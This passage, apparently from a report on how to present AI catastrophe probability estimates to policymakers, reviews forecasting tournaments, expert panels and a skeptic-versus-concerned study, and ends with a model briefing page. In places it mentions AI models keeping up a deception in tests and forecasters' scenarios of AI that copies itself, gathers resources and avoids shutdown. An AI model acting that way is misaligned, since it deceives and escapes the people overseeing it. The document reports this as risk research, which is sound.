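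The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but the budget office rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Environmental Protection Agency says its turbine analysis followed the 2003 text. It also quotes an executive order that requires agencies to quantify benefits as far as they "can be usefully estimated", which leaves some room for judgment. It is hard to see how that phrase could entirely exclude benefits that the agency estimated for decades with repeated support from outside reviewers.

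The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that an internal email applied the new wording to every proposal from the agency's air office, not just the turbine rule. The turbine rule took effect in March. A later notice, EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule.

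In June a federal appeals court unanimously refused to let the EPA abandon its 2024 standard for fine particles, as Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The agency had argued that its previous leaders should have considered the cost to businesses. The case was about the standard itself, so the ruling doesn't decide whether the agency may leave health benefits out of its analyses.

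People outside the agency have begun to publish the estimates it withholds. In November 2026, Hubbell and two colleagues estimated the air-pollution harm from repealing vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*. The article's opening summary gives that figure without a range. The public therefore still sees point estimates, but they now come from the agency's critics, and an official who distrusts them has no government estimate to compare them with.

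### The case against AI extinction probabilities

Circular A-4 is much less helpful for catastrophes. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the circular's guidance vague for cases where nobody can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. The chance that AI causes human extinction is an extreme example, since experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

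In an essay subtitled *How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these figures. They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities for unique events, and they don't object to researchers or companies doing so. But they argue that governments have to justify their use of power. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, it should be able to explain to the people who lose out why the danger is real.

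In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good forecasts. They argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

#### No similar past events

A car insurer can look up how often similar drivers have crashed. Choosing a different group of past cases, called a reference class, might change the insurer's estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

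They concede that this is a difference of degree, because no reference class is ever clearly correct. A forecaster could also break the problem into parts, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. History can inform estimates of some parts of an AI catastrophe, such as how often companies ignore safety warnings. But Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and the reviewers still thought its error bounds were far too narrow. No such records exist for the most important part of the AI problem, whether people would lose control of a system more capable than themselves. The premise is therefore mostly right, but it supports giving a very wide range as much as it supports giving no number.

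#### No adequate theory

A theory can help researchers estimate the risk of a global catastrophe no one has observed, such as one caused by an asteroid. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

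AI risk has no model comparable to the one for asteroids. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control. They add that even a good model can't give the probability that the model itself is wrong, so the final number is always partly a guess.

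That last step would rule out every risk estimate, because any model might be wrong. Regulators still use estimates for chemicals and dams, and analysts can judge roughly how likely a model is to be wrong from how often similar models have failed. But for AI extinction there is hardly any model to correct, and this is probably the hardest of their premises to answer. Anyone defending a figure of 5% has to explain why it isn't 0.05%, and an argument that catastrophe is possible doesn't explain that.

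#### No way to test the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record of forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can forecast extinction, for the same reason that it is little evidence that they can forecast alien landings. They also argue that an official can't tell from a forecaster's scores whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a 1 in a million risk is reported as 1 in 100. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

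These numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. The average difference in their Brier scores is

0.01³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

and its standard deviation on a single question is about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. The number of questions needed is then roughly

(1.645 × 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ / 3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 80,000

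Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so a tournament that asked only about such events would need about 800 questions. A simpler check is to look at 300 unrelated events that someone has each given a 1% chance. If none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, because correct estimates would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

We can therefore detect a forecaster who habitually reports tiny risks as 1%. Showing in the same way that 1 in 10,000 is too high would take about 30,000 events, more than any tournament is likely to include. A forecaster who did well on rare floods and coups might also have no special insight into AI. The premise holds for AI extinction, but more because the event is unlike anything in the record than because a test would need so many events.

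#### Estimates that lean high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to choose the higher end of a range.

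The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million. The forecaster can expect the best score by answering about 0.5%, the average of the two. Most people would put the middle value far lower, but 0.5% is the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

The concern that forecasters may be disproportionately worried people is fairer, though it suggests only the direction of the error, not its size. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because the burden of proof is on those asking for restrictions. That may be a good principle for limiting government power, but it doesn't help estimate the risk. An official who corrects only for exaggeration will bias the estimate downward.

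#### What governments should do

The essay recommends policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. It also advises governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which the authors consider unnecessary and likely to increase the danger.

A reader commenting on the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a policy should also do reasonably well if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, and the Institute of Medicine committee gave similar advice for deep uncertainty. The appeal to legitimacy also supports both sides, since reasonable people can reject either a burdensome restriction based on a disputed danger or exposure to that danger without a restriction.

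Another commenter pointed out that the usual estimate of asteroid risk assumes nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two experts who give 1% and 10% may just be assuming different precautions. The commenter concluded that the probabilities are useless, but an analyst could ask for the probability under a stated policy.

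Narayanan and Kapoor have good grounds for criticizing how officials use these figures. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who considered a 15% chance of doom a techno-optimistic view. They argue that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They want each forecast to come with an account of its method and evidence, so policymakers can judge whether these are enough. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, and in practice their request is closer to a demand for a confidence rating.

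### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Agencies sometimes withhold a range because they fear that people will trust them less if they publish it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read statistics on subjects such as immigration and global warming, either alone or with a statement of uncertainty.

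People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, for example by saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little. An agency worried about its reputation therefore has more reason to avoid a vague caveat than a range.

A range can even help. In the Bank of England experiment, readers who saw a fan chart relied more on the forecast after it had been wrong than readers who didn't, though reliance isn't quite the same as trust.

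Both sets of results mainly concern the public's reactions to familiar statistics with fairly narrow ranges. An official who hears that a risk lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 may react differently, and could reasonably question the experts' work. The experiments also compared a number with a range to a number without one, so they don't show what happens to trust when an agency gives no number. An agency that withholds figures for years and is then found to have had them would presumably lose more trust than if it had published them with a range, however wide.

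### When silence misleads less than a range

An analyst who can say only that a risk is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 2, with no idea which values are more likely, shouldn't present that range as an estimate. Readers tend to pick whichever end suits them, and printing the limits makes both look calculated. It is more honest to write that no estimate is possible, then describe the evidence and what would change the analyst's mind. The analyst should also withhold a range if they expect a minister's staff to pass on only one end of it. Leaving the number out also does little harm when the official would make the same choice anywhere in the range, provided the analyst explains that this is why it is missing.

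The case for withholding a number is weaker when other items in the same decision have figures. In the turbine analysis, the costs had dollar values and the deaths had a paragraph of description, so a very uncertain range for the deaths would have misled readers less than no range. Withholding a number is also worse when the analyst knows something useful but is reluctant to say it. The health experts who put the chance of an H5N1 pandemic at around 10% couldn't have defended 10% against 8%, but an official who heard nothing might have assumed 1% or 50%. If the decision can't wait, someone will act on a probability anyway, even if nobody writes it down. Opponents of a rule can then use the missing number to argue for delay, and the 2013 committee had warned that uncertainty in general could be used this way.

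Withholding a risk estimate for fine particles would clearly do more harm than giving one. The agency had large studies, probability distributions from twelve experts and decades of reviewed methods, and nearly all the experts thought the effect was real but disagreed about its size. Human extinction from AI is closer to the cases where giving a number does more harm, but it doesn't fit completely because officials already hear figures from laboratory heads, campaigners and forecasters. An analyst who refuses to discuss those figures leaves officials to judge them without help.

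If an analyst leaves a number out of a table but still reports a net total, readers may treat the missing item as zero, even if its row is marked "not estimated". If the missing item could reverse the result, the analyst should replace the total with the value of that item at which the decision would change.

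## What the spread in AI catastrophe estimates consists of

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause a defined disaster by a given date. Published figures range from below one in a million to above one in two. Some of these figures differ only because people were asked about different disasters or dates. More careful questions can remove those differences, but people who have answered the same question and argued about it for weeks still disagree widely.

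### The 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. They gave probabilities, explained their reasoning, and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. These are the median probabilities they gave for human extinction caused by AI:

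| By the year | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Estimates varied far more between individuals than between the two groups. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

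Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could check a forecast for 2100 any time soon. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. That is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems would forecast the same way. But the worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be, which is harder to explain without some bias.

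### Surveys of AI researchers

The other figure that officials often hear is 5%, the median answer in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, who answered a quite different question from the tournament's. Manifold's prediction-market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the wording. Researchers had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

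The 5% therefore isn't tied to any date. It also assumes that such AI will be built, and it covers any outcome that a researcher considers extremely bad, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The format probably discourages very small answers, because a researcher who thinks the chance is 1 in a million has to write 0.0001% in one box and make the other four add up to 99.9999%. It is much easier to write 0% or 1%. The tournament's 3% and the survey's 5% look similar, but nobody can tell from the figures whether the two groups agree.

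### Panels from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. One question asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

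| By the year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe of about this size by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. The 2026 median is slightly lower, even though it assumes rapid progress and AI has advanced faster since 2022 than most participants expected. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, but it is some reason to doubt that they have become much more worried.

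A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published very different results in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, reading one another's reasons between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even assuming people took cost-effective precautions, they put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

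The highest recent figures come from people who work on preventing AI catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who think the danger is negligible rarely choose this work, so the 25% median shouldn't be taken as the view of experts outside this community.

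### Different disasters

The MIT panel's estimate of "more than 10%" by 2030 and the other panel's estimate of 0.08% to 1% by the same year are for different events. The MIT panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The other panel defined it as an event that kills more than 800 million people. A very expensive cyberattack would meet the MIT panel's definition but fall far short of the other panel's.

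The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also answered a question about smaller disasters, which is closer to MIT's. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and at most a one-in-four chance that this would happen by 2031. Whether the MIT experts were more pessimistic depends on how their 18 risks overlap. If each has a 10% chance and they are unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

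1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the same few events would cause all 18, the chance could be little more than 10%. An official can't add up risks like these without knowing how they are connected.

IDM also writes that, under many frameworks for managing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is "intolerable". An official should check what those frameworks mean by a catastrophe before calling this risk intolerable. IDM puts the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI at "near 3 per cent", which was the experts' median, and doesn't mention the superforecasters' 0.38%.

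For smaller AI disasters, superforecasters gave higher estimates than experts, reversing the usual pattern. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters as a group therefore take AI risk seriously, even though they doubt that AI will kill everyone.

"P(doom)" has no fixed meaning. Some people use it for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The median from the February meeting of 59 people combined answers from participants who thought about the outcomes differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not be bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's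 values survived. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives today.

The phrase "caused by AI" is also unclear. In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war would count if AI had helped start it. Others treated war and pandemics as large dangers in their own right. So two forecasters could agree completely about what will happen and still report different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

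### Different dates and conditions

Risk estimates depend heavily on the date they cover. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and the experts' was 150 times as high. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but 8 times for 2100, so the two groups look far more divided about the earlier date. A newspaper could accurately report either ratio as the gap between them.

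Conditions matter as well. To turn the 2026 panel's figures into a single probability, an official needs to know how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is about

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

If rapid progress has a 90% chance, the average estimate is about 9%. This is a rough guide, because real progress could fall between the two scenarios and an average of medians isn't a median. But it shows that two people who agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be can give estimates that differ twofold just because they expect different kinds of AI.

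### Wording and answers near zero

During the tournament project, researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. These medians differ by a factor of about 1.5 million, far more than the difference between the tournament's experts and superforecasters. We can't tell how much of the gap came from the odds format and how much from the examples. Experts who have thought about the subject would presumably be less affected, but they may still be affected.

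Survey designers can misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the expert panel after readers found that it had incorrectly presented a question asking forecasters to predict other people's judgments. The discussion below the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

Small details in a question's wording can also decide whether a forecast comes true. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count this, because Anthropic had already released the models, though many officials would have assumed that it counted.

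Careless answers near zero explain much of the eleven-order spread among superforecasters. Someone who considers the risk negligible might type 0.0001% or 0.0000000001% without meaning much by the difference. Those answers are six orders of magnitude apart, but in a world of 8 billion people they correspond to about 8,000 expected deaths and less than one-hundredth of a death. Moving from 1% to 10% is only one order of magnitude, but it raises expected deaths from 80 million to 800 million. It is accurate to say that experts differ by eleven orders of magnitude, but most of that spread is among people who all think extinction is extremely unlikely.

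Some near-zero answers are sincere. A person may believe that killing every human is practically impossible, and 1 in a billion is a reasonable way to express that. An analyst can check whether an answer is sincere by asking if the forecaster would defend it against a number a thousand times higher.

### What eight weeks of argument left

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why people disagree. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated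 online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

The main question was about an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million. Lohn at one point calls this outcome extinction, but it is slightly broader. Lohn also suggests that the two groups could have had the same evidence for catastrophe in mind.

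| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the start | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The organizers had chosen people who disagreed. Every skeptic had given a probability below 1% in the tournament, and the organizers expected every concerned participant to be above 10%. The 250-fold gap at the start is therefore partly a result of the selection, and quoting it as the typical disagreement between experts would be a mistake. The study can show how much of such a gap remains after a serious attempt to close it.

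Nearly all of the gap between the concerned and skeptical participants' estimates remained after they discussed their disagreement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything the skeptics had said. The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

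The spread among the skeptics shrank. Their highest estimate was 30 million times their lowest at the start and 20,000 times at the end, while their median hardly moved. This fits the idea that people often don't hold the most extreme estimates near zero firmly. One skeptic's estimate rose only because the original contained a typing error.

#### Where the gap is

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups about less severe disasters and longer periods. The broadest category included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

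| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.10% | 25% | 250 | 25 |
| Death of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any outcome in the broadest category by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 5 | 27 |
| Any outcome in the broadest category within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

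The ratio falls quickly as the disaster becomes less complete, but the last column shows that the gap stays between 25 and 31 percentage points for every outcome by 2100. Whether a few people would survive is therefore not the groups' main disagreement, and an official comparing expected losses would still get very different answers from them. The gap narrows only when the period is extended to 1,000 years.

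Timing is therefore a large part of the real disagreement. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100 and 4% after. The skeptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. These medians come from separate questions, so they don't add up exactly to the totals in the table. The median date when participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said this would never happen.

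This was true even though both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the skeptics expected the remaining tasks to matter a great deal, as they have for self-driving cars. They thought robotics would lag behind and gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

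#### The beliefs behind it

Besides timing, Rosenberg and colleagues identify three questions that divided the groups: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be even for a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warning signs. Most of the disagreement was about what AI would do by itself. The groups' median probabilities that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%, while their medians for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.03% and 0.5%.

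The two groups reached these beliefs from different starting points. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

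Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* debated this last point. One argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade a group of skilled forecasters is probably not good enough. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, because a skeptic can always point out that it has never happened before. Both have a point, but the reply only explains why the concerned group relies on such arguments and doesn't show that they are reliable. The skeptics' failure to be persuaded is also evidence, though it is weaker than it looks when their own method would have given a low probability to any unprecedented event.

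#### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 developments by 2030 that might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

In one representative pair, the skeptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the skeptic would rise to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, widening the gap. If testers didn't, the two would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%. Weighing both possibilities, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the expected gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median skeptic would react more strongly, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that testers would find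 the abilities.

Other developments would change only one group's estimates. If most people who had thought carefully about how to make AI safe agreed on a theoretical solution, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median among skeptics wouldn't change. Participants also disagreed about whether some developments would raise or lower the risk. Ten thought explosive economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it less likely, and four saw no effect.

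Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%. Following people whose judgment you trust can be sensible, but it means that estimates from eleven members of one community aren't eleven independent opinions, which matters for any method of pooling them.

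The groups disagreed less about what to do than one would expect from their estimates. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high".

### Which group to believe

Forecasters' accuracy on questions that have already been resolved gives officials little reason so far to trust one group's long-run estimates over another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Among the experts, accuracy on these questions had no meaningful relationship to the long-run risk they had predicted.

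On AI itself, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three standard tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
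| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' longer timelines, and so to raise their estimates for this century somewhat. It is much less informative about whether a very capable AI would try to kill people or could succeed, and the groups disagreed about those questions too.

Agreement between the groups would not remove all the uncertainty either. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. That result covers all the panel's questions, not catastrophe alone, but it suggests that a chart of experts' point estimates can leave out about as much uncertainty as it shows.

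Most of the paired study's short-term questions will have answers by 2030. The institute expects to know then which side better predicted the near future of AI, but it leaves open how much that should affect trust in the same people's estimates for 2100.

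## How to present AI catastrophe estimates to policymakers

Suppose a minister has to decide next month whether to back a new safety rule for AI companies and asks for one page on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The 2023 study of 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants is a good source for that page because both groups answered the same question, heard each other's arguments and explained what would change their minds.

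An analyst can build the page in six steps. The reasons for all six come from research on medicine, epidemics, climate, air pollution and national security, so it is an inference that they also apply to officials who deal with AI.

### Building the page

The analyst should first state the event and the deadline in full. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient materials, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance or over what period. "P(doom) is 10%" has the same fault and also doesn't define doom. "Existential catastrophe" needs a definition too, since many readers would include a disaster that killed half of humanity, but the 2023 study didn't.

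A table comes next, with a column for each group showing the number of people, the median estimate, and the lowest and highest estimates. In the COVID-19 experiments, people who saw only a pooled forecast tended to give narrower ranges than people who saw every team's forecast. Without the number of people, readers could mistake the median of 11 people for the view of a whole profession. The table should use the estimates participants gave at the end, after hearing the other side.

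The third step is to explain how the organizers chose the participants and what the participants know. Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good, and they often worry about AI. An official should know that the funder helped pick one side, though this doesn't make that side wrong. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions but are generalists.

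The analyst then rates the evidence. National security officials responded to separate statements about how reliable the evidence was, how much analysts disagreed and whether more work could change the estimate, so the page should cover all three. It should also give the evidence for and against a catastrophe, as Lohn recommends. Test results need particular care. In one study that Lohn cites, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. But the simulations resembled the two-power world of around 1960, and nobody knows how closely real leaders would follow such advice, so the 95% figure is much better evidence about the models than about the chance of a nuclear war.

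The fifth step is to name the beliefs that divide the groups. Four of the seven former environmental officials found a chart of the sources of uncertainty very helpful, and a short list of beliefs serves a similar purpose. The analyst can leave out AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning about these would do little to settle the disagreement.

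Finally, the page should give an observation that would change each group's estimate, usually a different one for each group. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about AI safety research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power.

People can easily give careless answers about what would change their minds, so the analyst should check the arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

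estimate now = (chance of the finding × estimate if it happens) + (chance it doesn't × estimate if it doesn't)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring finding. The finding would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If someone says that a finding would halve their estimate but that its absence would change nothing, their answers are inconsistent unless they think the finding is almost impossible. The analyst should ask them again.

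### The finished briefing

The page could look like this:

#### The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100

How likely is AI to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, beginning before 2100? A collapse counts only if, for at least a million years, the world has fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Two groups gave these answers after eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023:

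| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 |
| Median estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
| Median as chances in a million | 1,200 | 200,000 |

The organizers chose people who disagreed, so the gap may not be typical of experts. The equal numbers on each side also don't show how common each view is. Nine skeptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The concerned participants were researchers recommended by the study's funder and members of the effective altruism movement.

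The evidence is thin on both sides. Many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and some AI models have kept up a deception in tests, which both support a high estimate. The case for a low estimate is that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this. Informed people's estimates differ widely, and a few more months of study probably won't get them to agree.

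Both groups expect AI to outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. They disagree about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

If testers find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If most people who have thought carefully about AI safety agree on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% (the group's figure before the discussion) to 2%.

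In a separate 2026 survey, AI experts estimated the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

### Three misleading versions

The briefing includes the last paragraph because the 2023 forecasts are more than three years old. The analyst should also check whether testers have already reported the finding that would shift the skeptics' views.

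An analyst could reduce the same data to "Experts put the risk at about 10%," which is the average of the two medians. No skeptic finished above 2%, and the average depends on the organizers' decision to recruit equal numbers of skeptics and concerned participants. If they had recruited 18 skeptics and 4 concerned participants, and the medians had stayed the same, the weighted average would have been 3.7%.

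"Estimates range from 0.1% to 25%" is misleading in another way. The figures are the two groups' medians before the discussion, but they look like the lowest and highest answers. Individual answers at that point ranged from 0.0000001% to 65%. The statement also omits that the figures come from two groups with different reasons for their estimates.

"Experts disagree" is the safest of the three to write but the least useful, because it would be just as true if half the experts said 1% and the other half said 2%. An official could easily take it as a reason to wait, even though some skeptics were also worried, including one who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

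The minister's staff will probably shorten the page, so the analyst should write the short version for them. It could read: "In a 2023 study of people chosen because they disagreed, the median skeptic put the chance that AI ends or permanently cripples civilization by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the median concerned researcher put it at 20%." This keeps the event, the date, both estimates and the warning about how the organizers chose people.

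Before sending the briefing, the analyst could show it to a few officials and ask them what event it covers, how far apart the groups' estimates are and what would change each group's estimate. The analyst could show half of the officials one of the misleading versions instead, to test whether the longer page helps.

### Ordinary and logarithmic axes

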